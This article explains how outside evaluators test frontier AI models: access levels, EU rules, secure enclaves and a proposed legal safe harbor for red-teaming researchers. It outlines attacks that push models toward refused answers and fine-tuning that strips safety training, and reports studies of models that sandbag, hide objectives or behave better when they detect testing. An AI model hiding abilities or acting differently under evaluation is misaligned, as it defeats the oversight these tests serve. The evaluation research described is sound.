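# Third-party access for AI evaluators: audits, structured access and safe harbor

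## What access an outside evaluator can have

An external evaluation of an AI model is a test of the model, or a check of its developer's safety claims, by someone outside the company that built it. Developers of the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test each new model before release and publish a summary of the results in a system card. They look mainly for abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. External evaluators repeat some of these tests and add their own, so that governments and the public don't have to rely only on the company's word. An evaluation may be an audit, which is a structured assessment against stated claims or standards, or red teaming, in which testers try to make the model fail or misbehave.

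How much an evaluator can learn depends on what the company lets the evaluator see and do. One company may let evaluators type questions into an early version of a model for a week. Another may give them access to the model's internals, its training data and the results of the company's own tests. Both could truthfully report that outsiders had tested the model, so the phrase "external testing" means little without a description of the access given.

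### Who the evaluators are

Some evaluators work at the developer's invitation. METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio have all tested unreleased models this way. METR is a nonprofit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models, and SecureBio is a biosecurity group.

Government institutes do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute wrote in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that its mission is to equip governments with an empirical understanding of how safe the most advanced systems are. In October 2024 it and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes their access as lasting a "limited period". The British institute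 has no regulation to enforce and depends on the companies' consent. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported from the Financial Times. The European Union's AI Office has stronger powers. Under the part of the EU's AI Act set out on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may evaluate a general-purpose model itself and the Commission may appoint independent experts, and companies that refuse face fines.

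Many researchers have no arrangement with the company and use the public product as any customer does. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the product's safety filters may hide what the model can do, and that usage limits may keep samples too small for sound statistics. These researchers also can't discover a danger until the model is on the market.

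### From black box to white box

The terms used to describe access come from how language models work. A model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. When it processes text, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. It then gives every possible next word or word fragment a score, called a logit, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks a word or fragment. A gradient measures how much some feature of the output would change if each weight, or each number in the input, changed very slightly. Developers use gradients to train models. Fine-tuning is further training, usually short, that changes the weights of a finished model. Many recent models also write a chain of thought, a passage of working before the answer, which companies often hide from ordinary users.

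*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) takes the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from security and software testing and adds two of its own. The paper argues for deeper access, but readers can use its definitions without accepting that argument.

With **black-box access**, an evaluator can write inputs, send them to the model and study the outputs. This lets them run a test set (a fixed list of questions with a way of marking the answers) or try by hand to talk the model out of a refusal, neither of which is possible with only the company's documents.

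**Grey-box access** adds limited information about the model's inner workings, such as some of its activations or the probabilities it gives to possible next words. With those probabilities, a tester can attack the model by changing a prompt a little at a time and keeping each change that makes a forbidden answer more probable, even while the model still refuses. A black-box tester sees only the refusals and can't tell which changes are helping.

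**De facto white-box access** lets the evaluator run any process on the model indirectly, such as through an interface, but not copy its weights. Casper and colleagues class it as a very light shade of grey-box access. Unlike more limited forms of grey-box access, it lets the evaluator use gradients to calculate which changes to an input would push the model hardest towards a forbidden answer.

**White-box access** is full access to the system, including its weights, activations and gradients, with the ability to fine-tune it. Casper and colleagues' table matching techniques to access lists no further tests for white-box access beyond those possible with de facto white-box access. It adds only the ability to copy the weights, which matters a great deal for security but is not a way of testing the system.

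**Outside-the-box access** covers information about how the company made the model and how people use it: source code, documentation, training data, deployment details and findings from internal tests. An evaluator with the training data can look for biases in it, or check whether it contains questions from a test set that the model could have memorised. Neither check is possible with the weights alone, and an evaluator with only documents cannot query the model, so outside-the-box access is not on the same scale as access to the model itself. Its quality varies widely, from a short public summary to complete records of training and testing.

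Structured access means that the company keeps the model and lets others use it under controlled conditions, through an interface or in a secure setting. The term refers more to how the company gives access than to how much it gives.

### Access, information and time

Charnock and colleagues wanted a vocabulary that companies, evaluators and policymakers could use to state what an evaluator received. They distinguish between access to the model, information about the model, and time.

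The 2026 paper keeps the black, grey and white scale for access to the model but classifies some kinds of access differently. It counts viewing the chain of thought as black-box access and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. Casper and colleagues' 2024 paper allowed fine-tuning only from de facto white-box access upwards. Moving fine-tuning makes some sense, because companies already sell customers a form of it through an interface, but it means "grey-box" covers more in the 2026 paper than in the 2024 one.

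Under one scheme, an evaluator can receive four types of information: training data, the model's deployment configuration, internal evaluations, and safety mitigations. Disclosure of each can be minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For internal evaluations, a minimal disclosure might be a yes-or-no statement about whether the company's results agree with the evaluator's. OpenAI has given METR a statement of this kind. A substantial disclosure would describe the methods and sample sizes, and a comprehensive one would include the full reports and red-teaming transcripts.

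The time evaluators have affects how useful the other two are. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or re-run those that failed. A company that allows only a few days also gains little by handing over long documents that nobody will have time to read. Log-probabilities (the model's next-word probabilities on a logarithmic scale) make a short period more useful, because they reduce the random variation in results and so the number of samples an evaluator needs. Over a longer period, the company may keep changing the model, and the version under test may no longer resemble the one it releases.

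Out of these pieces the paper builds three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each including everything in the level before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Queries before release; chain of thought; versions from different points in training; a "helpful-only" version without training to refuse; safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data; control over how the model picks words; log-probabilities; the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator specifies; direct access to the filters |
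| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training; system prompt (the model's standing instructions); assertions about internal results; a description of safeguards and how well they perform | Settings for tools and sampling; detailed methods of internal evaluations | Breakdown of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts; thresholds at which filters act |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
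| When it might fit | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | A significant jump in capability | A step-change in capability, a release decision that depends on the results, or reliable privacy-preserving tools |

The short labels do not match the contents exactly. Charnock and colleagues call AL1 "black-box model access and minimal information", yet it includes details of the safeguards that they rank as substantial. They also say AL1 evaluators have too little time to design their own tests, but their table gives those evaluators at least 20 business days, the same minimum as AL2. The levels are a first attempt that Charnock and colleagues expect to revise. A company can also mix levels, for instance by giving deep access to the model and little information about it.

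### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The figure of 20 business days comes from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way of complying with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting assumed the chapter would cover between 5 and 15 companies.

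Charnock and colleagues write that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The wording differs slightly in the full text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, where signatories promise independent external evaluators "adequate access, information, time, and other resources". The appendix lists deeper kinds of access, including activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, but only "as appropriate", which leaves open when a company has to grant them. It gives 20 business days or more as an example of a period that is appropriate for most risks and methods, not as a fixed quota.

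A company need not bring in outside evaluators if the new model is no riskier than one it has already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any. Exempt or not, it must describe to the AI Office the access it gave or arrange for the evaluators to do so. After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chain of thought, and the corresponding version with the fewest mitigations.

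The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art, or more innovative methods that go beyond it. Charnock and colleagues match their levels to these three standards. They count AL1 as best practice because companies already accept black-box access before release as normal. They treat AL2 as the state of the art because companies have at some point given outsiders most of what it includes. OpenAI, for example, has offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities. AL3 matches the third standard because it goes beyond anything they found in use for closed models.

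This is one interpretation, and the paper notes that the Code leaves room for others. Two parts of the Code suggest that AL1 would often fall short. In a recital, the signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often require" at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The appendix on evaluations also requires state-of-the-art effort to draw out a model's full abilities, and gives fine-tuning as an example. In the paper's scheme, fine-tuning is available only from AL2.

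No official guidance seems to have settled the matter since. The nearest thing is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026. It lets the Commission demand very deep access, including source code, weights and everything the company's employees can reach, and have the company switch off any logging of what the Commission does. But it applies to evaluations that the Commission carries out or commissions, not to those by evaluators a company invites. In October 2026 the AI Office published a workshop report on how to score evaluators' qualifications and independence, introduced on the European Commission's page *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. On 27 November the office invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-like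 access to a company's systems and staff. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists what access "could be appropriate" for them as one of the questions for discussion.

### What evaluators have received

In ordinary testing before a release, evaluators have usually had far less time than the 20 business days in the Code's example. In the best-known case, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week, according to Charnock and colleagues. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* has sections on both organisations' tests. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, the institute received an early snapshot of the model on 22 September 2025, five working days before Anthropic launched the model on 29 September.

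Other cases that miclchen collected from system cards and evaluators' reports look similar:

- METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, in a single week.
- METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max took two weeks in November 2025. It had the first version on 4 November and preliminary findings on 14 November.
- SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, which makes eight days including a weekend.

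Some of these figures give the time between access and launch, and others give the time evaluators spent working, so they are a poor basis for ranking companies. Still, Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given external evaluators more than 20 business days.

The depth of access is harder to establish, because companies report it inconsistently. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field in January 2024, the voluntary audits they knew of had involved black-box access and a little documentation. Two years later, Charnock and colleagues still found evaluators often restricted to black-box access, although some could now read the chain of thought. OpenAI and Anthropic had gone somewhat further with safeguards, giving the British and American institutes several versions of their safety filters, along with details of how the filters were built, the scores they produced and weaknesses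 the companies already knew about. No company appeared to have told evaluators more about its training data than AL1 would require. As of January 2026, no external evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

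## Whether querying a model is enough, and how deeper access can be given securely

Most external evaluators of closed models can do little more than send prompts and read replies. How much that matters depends on what they want to find out. Casper and colleagues argue that this access is not enough for a rigorous audit, while at least one experienced auditor thinks it usually is enough.

### The limits of black-box testing

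One argument against black-box testing is that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that there are vastly more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe, where a token is a word or word fragment. Evaluators therefore have to guess which prompts matter, and they mostly find the kinds of failure they already had in mind. They are likely to miss backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and jailbreaks that nobody has invented yet.

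Even a large test with no failures can't rule out many failures in deployment. Suppose an evaluator sends a model 10,000 prompts, drawn at random from the kind that real users send, and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the model fails on no more than about 3 in 10,000 such prompts. Over 100 million uses, that could still mean about 30,000 failures. This limit applies only to typical use and doesn't cover someone deliberately searching for rare prompts that cause failures.

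The calculation also holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites evidence that capable models can recognise when they are being red teamed and suppress their misbehaviour. If so, a clean result is weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use, however many prompts the evaluator sends.

Casper and colleagues list several other problems. An evaluator outside the system can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a filter in front of it. A company that knows the test questions can train the model to do well on them without fixing the underlying flaw. The model's explanations of its answers don't help much either, because they often don't match the process that produced those answers.

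### What deeper access adds

Attacks that use gradients work very well on image-recognition systems, where an attacker can adjust every pixel slightly. They are harder with text, because a word can't be adjusted slightly, but researchers have found ways around this. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. Researchers created some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running such methods on open models and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. So closed models have these weaknesses too, but an evaluator can find some of them without deeper access by developing attacks on an open model.

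An evaluator can also alter the model's activations directly rather than through a prompt. Some failures are easier to trigger this way, because concepts that affect the model's behaviour are represented more directly in its activations than in text. If the model stays safe, that is stronger evidence of its safety than passing tests that use only prompts. A failure is harder to interpret, since there may be no prompt that would have the same effect.

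Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal numbers, such as its activations, represent. Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of this work with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users' biases. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model answers differently once a user has mentioned being conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the evaluator can only compare answers, and an untested pair of prompts could still reveal a difference. With access to the activations, the evaluator can train a classifier, a small program that sorts examples into categories, to identify the user's politics from them. If no classifier could do this, the model would have no information about the user's politics to act on. That would be better evidence against this kind of sycophancy than any number of matching answers. But a capable model will probably keep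 track of what its user has said, and a successful classifier shows only that the model has the information. The evaluator still has to find out whether the model panders.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. Training on a small number of examples can undo a model's safety training. An evaluator who tries this learns what the model could do if someone stole its weights, or if the company sold fine-tuning to customers.

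Outside-the-box information, such as training data and company documents, helps evaluators decide what to examine. If they know that a narrow group of people produced the training examples, they can check for that group's biases. If they know what the company has already tested, they can test something else. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. Company documents can also show how managers responded when an internal test went badly, which evaluators couldn't learn from the model itself.

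### The case for judging systems by their outcomes

Cathy O'Neil, who does black-box audits at her own company, answered the paper's criticisms of such audits in *Black box auditing is fine*, a February 2024 post on her blog mathbabe. The first criticism was that auditors have to guess which inputs matter. O'Neil says that instead of guessing, she gets all the historical data she can and checks how the system treated real people. Another criticism was that black-box auditors can't examine a system's parts separately. She replies that an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and that finding out where is a job for the people who fix it.

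The paper also warned that a system can pass tests for discrimination while its reasoning is biased. O'Neil doesn't think auditors should care about the reasoning, so long as the system consistently passes a battery of tests. She agrees that black-box explanations of a system's decisions are unreliable, but only because she thinks nearly all explanations of algorithms are nonsense, and she wants auditors to measure harm instead. She also agrees that black-box tests give little help with repairs, but she prefers that, because an auditor the company also paid for repairs would have a reason to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones.

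Google made a related claim in 2021 while lobbying over the draft EU AI Act. It said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues quote the claim and call it unsubstantiated. It is plausible for source code, because a language model's code sets out how to train and run it, but what the model has learned is in the weights. An auditor who reads the code therefore won't discover much about how the model behaves. This reasoning doesn't apply to access to the weights, activations or gradients.

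O'Neil's case is strong for systems that already make decisions about people, such as which patients get extra care. Records of those decisions exist and show the harm, and sound reasoning wouldn't excuse a discriminatory result. An unreleased model has no such records. Its evaluators are also often looking for behavior that one determined person might elicit, and even a complete record of ordinary use might not include it.

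Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much access matters for different questions. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, varying the networks' size, number of queries and level of access to the system under audit. In one task, the auditor estimated the gap between a system's average predictions for two groups of people, across 1,650 small classifiers. For all but the smallest auditor networks, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected because the gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs.

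In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the system's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Auditors that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance at spotting this, no matter how large they were or how many queries they made. They improved once they could see the system's internals. Both tasks used toy systems, but the second points to a weakness in O'Neil's method, since her data often comes from the company under audit. Black-box tests may well be enough to detect discrimination in outcomes if the auditor can trust the records.

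### Experiments with planted flaws

To compare auditing methods, researchers need to know the right answer in advance, so they often train a flaw into a model and see whether auditors can find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues planted an objective in a model and had four teams look for it. Three teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal and colleagues write that a team with the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an ordinary interface failed. This supports the case for deeper access, but only one team had restricted access, and its failure may have had other causes. The comparison also can't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data.

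White-box tools did less well in later experiments that used AI models as auditors. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective techniques included prefilling, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer ("My secret is") and lets the model continue. Tools that read the model's activations also helped, but less.

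*AuditBench* is a larger test of the same kind. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses.

- With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs.
- With the three best black-box tools, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts, it succeeded in 52% to 58%.
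- White-box tools raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models, but on the hardest group they made it slightly worse.

Success with a white-box tool can mislead evaluators about the need for deeper access, because black-box tools may work better. In one case, the investigator found a hidden bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts. Two black-box tools each raised the figure to 15.

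These results weaken the simple argument that more access means better audits. But they don't show that ordinary users' access is enough, because some of the "black-box" techniques, such as making the model write the user's side of a conversation, need more control than a normal chat product gives. The investigator also often failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence, so a more capable one might get more out of the white-box tools. The auditor couldn't fine-tune the model or search its training data in either experiment.

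Fine-tuning did better in an experiment on sandbagging, which means hiding an ability during a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify those two. The second team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining activations. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three of the other models. With up to 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which was still worse than chance.

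But training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so the auditors couldn't treat an improvement as proof that a model had been hiding anything. For an evaluator who mainly wants to know how dangerous a model is, recovering the hidden ability may matter more than proving it was hidden. The sandbagging was artificial, however, and Taylor and colleagues warn that real sandbagging may be harder to undo.

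The strongest quantitative evidence for deeper access comes from Che and colleagues, two of whom, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, also co-wrote the original 2024 paper. They tried to recover hazardous biology knowledge from 65 versions of an open model, Llama 3 8B, that had been trained to forget it. Five of their methods changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model's weights or activations. The version with the best balance of forgetting and general usefulness scored 26% on a multiple-choice biology test before any attack, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised its score to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%, close to the original model's 70%.

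On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best of the five prompt attacks. On 60 of the 65, it also matched or beat a separate attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. An evaluator could therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might achieve. The estimate may be too cautious for a closed model whose users can't fine-tune it, and all the evidence comes from one small base model.

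The evidence from lie detection is more mixed. Goyal and colleagues tested detectors on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. They scored each detector by how often it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors trained on 3,000 transcripts without activations scored 0.90. Detectors that also used activations from one layer of the model scored 0.92 after training on only 100 transcripts, and further layers added almost nothing. But when detectors with full access were tested on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

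So far, the evidence for letting evaluators fine-tune a model is better than the evidence for letting them read its activations. This matters for security because a company can offer fine-tuning through an interface without revealing much about the model's internals.

### What companies risk

The most serious risk is that someone steals the weights. Evaluators can also learn a good deal about the weights without downloading them. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and architecture, and Casper and colleagues warn that certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct parts of the model. Evaluators may also learn how to get past the company's safety filters, or have a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, and either would be useful to criminals if it leaked.

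Trade secrets can leak without theft, because an evaluator who works for several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Casper and colleagues answer that employees may be a bigger risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from their rivals. Deeper access also takes staff time to set up the safeguards, negotiate the terms and answer the evaluators' questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest adopting common standards for evaluations, which would leave less to negotiate, and assigning one staff member to deal with the evaluators.

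### Research interfaces and mock models

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, proposed structured access, usually through the cloud, to offer the public a model's safe uses without spreading its dangerous ones. An ordinary chatbot already works this way, so evaluators need deeper access. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggested special logins that give researchers more access than commercial users get. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined what access researchers need and proposed "minimal sufficient access", meaning enough to do the research without helping the model's capabilities to spread.

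Commercial interfaces that offer fine-tuning and log-probabilities provide part of this deeper access. An interface that would let evaluators run any analysis without copying the weights is harder to build, because the results of some analyses could reveal the weights. Casper and colleagues want a process in which a company can object to a particular request and get a ruling. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) similarly recommended that policymakers create an access programme with an independent mediator.

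Another approach is to give evaluators a mock model and mock data. They can inspect these freely while they write their tests, and the company then runs the finished tests on the real model. The evaluators never handle anything secret, but they have to trust the company to run the tests honestly.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave could remove much of the need for that trust. It is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip issues a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. The company and the evaluator both check this fingerprint before the company sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the test. The enclave runs only code that both have approved.

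In 2024 the British institute and Anthropic took part in a trial of this idea with GPT-2, by then a very old model, and five test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic trial. Google put Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model, into an enclave. AVERI, an AI evaluation research institute, tested it on private questions that no model had ever processed. Google didn't see the questions, and AVERI didn't see the weights.

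Enclaves add little computing overhead. Trask and colleagues cite under 5%. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) gives under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. The slow parts are agreeing contracts and reviewing code.

The trial also left some gaps. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, because Google judged it too much work to replace the proprietary parts. An enclave protects its users only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them, and here Google was both the cloud provider and the company being tested. The model ran on a single chip, but the largest models need many, and connecting many enclaves securely is left to future work. AVERI only sent prompts and read replies, so the trial showed how to keep a black-box test confidential. Nobody has yet shown that an enclave can support white-box analysis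 of a frontier model.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and Marino (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose having an enclave sign the audit's results for a public register, so that users could check that the model answering them is the one the auditors tested.

### On-site rooms and legal duties

A simpler option is to have evaluators work in a secure room at the company's offices. There they can work directly with the weights and change their methods as they go, which is difficult through an interface. Casper and colleagues compare this to nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Companies can add ordinary security measures, such as temporary accounts, background checks, escorts and logs of every file opened. None of this requires new technology, and outside evaluators did work on company premises in 2026. However, it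 takes a lot of staff time, and only a few evaluators can take part.

Financial auditing is a model for the legal side. Auditors see their clients' most sensitive records, and confidentiality clauses, training and detailed contracts limit how they can use those records. American law adds common professional standards, rules against conflicts of interest and a regulator that can punish auditors who misuse what they learn. AI companies can already use similar contracts. The standards and penalties would need legislation, and Casper and colleagues are unsure that a company could hold visiting auditors to their duties as firmly as its own staff without them.

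## A safe harbor for researchers whom no company has invited

Research interfaces, enclaves and secure rooms help only evaluators whom a company has agreed to work with. Everyone else has to open an ordinary account and accept the terms of service, which usually forbid the tests most likely to reveal a flaw. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon has to ask it, which breaks the rules. The company can then close the account or sue.

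*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue people researching in good faith or suspend their accounts. The idea comes from computer security, where many companies publish rules for outside hackers and promise not to sue those who follow them. AI companies had already made some such promises, but mostly for traditional security bugs, such as a way into someone else's account. The proposal would extend them to research on anything a company's usage policy forbids, including hate speech, misinformation and jailbreaks.

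### How much research the rules prevent

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Only Google and Inflection gave users any explanation when they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. Meta and Anthropic offered legal protection for security research but kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. They could therefore withdraw the protection from someone whose findings embarrassed them.

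The paper reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper omits most details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were or whether some were reasonable.

It describes only one case, that of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper. Southen and Gary Marcus had written that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney banned Southen, who opened two more accounts to finish the project. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Midjourney banned those too and kept the subscription fees. The company also added a warning to its terms that users who tried to violate intellectual property rights might face legal action or a permanent ban.

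The evidence that fear changes what researchers study is weaker, because it comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. They describe researchers choosing milder tests, sharing results only with friends, and waiting to see what happens to whoever goes first. The authors note that their sample excludes anyone the risks had already deterred, so it may understate the problem. But they were also arguing for a policy change, and nobody has measured how much research the rules prevent.

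The Copyright Office describes a study of jailbreaks that left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to suspension. But the Office also lists several studies that tested OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's products without apparent trouble, and Longpre and colleagues themselves say that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. Suspension stops some projects, but many others go ahead in breach of the terms.

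### What each side would promise

Longpre and colleagues drafted two commitments for companies to adopt. Under the legal safe harbor, a company would:

- not threaten or bring legal action against anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure policy;
- make no claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act for getting around technical protections;
- treat the research as "authorized" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and similar state laws;
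- waive any of its own terms that forbid the research, but only for that purpose;
- make it known that the researcher acted in good faith if someone else sues.

The technical safe harbor deals with accounts. The company would:

- make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research;
- not restrict research because the results might hurt the company;
- run an access programme with independent, transparent and timely review of proposals;
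- offer a transparent appeal when it restricts an account for alleged misuse;
- restore the account if it turns out to have penalised good-faith research.

The second set is less strict than the first, because a company that promises reasonable efforts can still suspend a researcher by mistake. The researcher's protection then depends largely on how well the appeal works.

In return, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers and report flaws promptly. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would break the law. They would not invade anyone's privacy, disrupt the service or destroy data. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would have to stop, report it at once and delete their copies.

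### Two American laws

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal law against hacking, allows civil lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. A company might argue that a customer who attacks its model has exceeded their access, although Longpre and colleagues note that applying the Act to attacks on AI models is legally complicated. The proposed promise to treat research as authorized would remove most of the basis for such a claim.

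Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, for example by breaking the encryption on a DVD. Software can be copyrighted, so researchers worried that a company might claim that its safety filters are such a measure and that jailbreaking its model circumvents them.

A company that promises not to sue a researcher can't guarantee that prosecutors won't bring charges. Many violations of the 1986 Act are also crimes, as are wilful, for-profit violations of section 1201. In some countries, generating certain content, particularly some images and videos, is illegal whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, create safe harbors of their own. Their model is a 2022 statement by the US Department of Justice that prosecutors should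 not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy is about security flaws, so someone testing a chatbot for racial bias could not be sure it applied.

### Who counts as a good-faith researcher

Longpre and colleagues answer the objection that criminals would claim to be researchers by saying that the protection would depend on what people did, not on who they said they were. Anyone claiming it would have to show afterwards, in court if necessary, that they had followed the rules. Longpre and colleagues also insist that the company must not be the only judge of good faith, which they call the most important condition of the legal safe harbor.

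This is a good answer for lawsuits, because a fraudster gains little from a promise not to sue that covers only people who report what they find and avoid harming anyone. But these conditions also leave honest researchers uncertain of their protection until someone has reviewed what they did.

The answer works less well for accounts. A court can take months to decide whether someone acted in good faith, but a company that sees an account collecting instructions for making a toxin has to decide immediately. If it wrongly leaves the account open, a later ruling won't get the instructions back. Longpre and colleagues accept that the hard part of a technical safe harbor is telling researchers from malicious users, and they suggest two ways to do it.

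One proposal is for trusted outside bodies, such as universities and nonprofits, to approve researchers in advance. Each body would have its own access keys, choose who could use them and answer for any misuse. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. A company could undermine the arrangement by choosing only a few partners or leaving out its critics, so the paper suggests that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a US government programme that gives researchers computing power and data, help choose the partners.

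The other is an independent appeal after a suspension. In the paper's sketch, researchers first register their names, institutions, timetable and the forbidden topics they plan to test. When the company's systems flag an account, staff look for a registration and can suspend the account if they find none. Otherwise, they check that the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, that the violations match the plan, and that the researcher hasn't broken the disclosure rules. A researcher who is suspended anyway can appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer and with a time limit of perhaps 30 days.

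Registration would make it harder for criminals to pose as researchers. But the check on institutional affiliation is hard to reconcile with the principle that conduct matters more than identity. It might well have excluded Southen, who appears in the paper without an institution.

### What a safe harbor cannot give

The proposal covers only models that are already public, so it would not help researchers find dangers before release. It also would not give them a model's activations or let them fine-tune it, so the objections to black-box testing would still apply. Companies could still change a model in the middle of a study or withdraw useful data such as word probabilities. Longpre and colleagues call the technical safe harbor a precondition for such wider access, because earlier or deeper access is of little use to researchers whose accounts the company can close at will.

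### The petition for a copyright exemption

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from section 1201 on the advice of the Copyright Office. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. Supporters, several of whom co-wrote the safe harbor paper, asked for a broader version that also covered other harmful outputs. The Office recommended refusal in October 2024, and the Librarian agreed.

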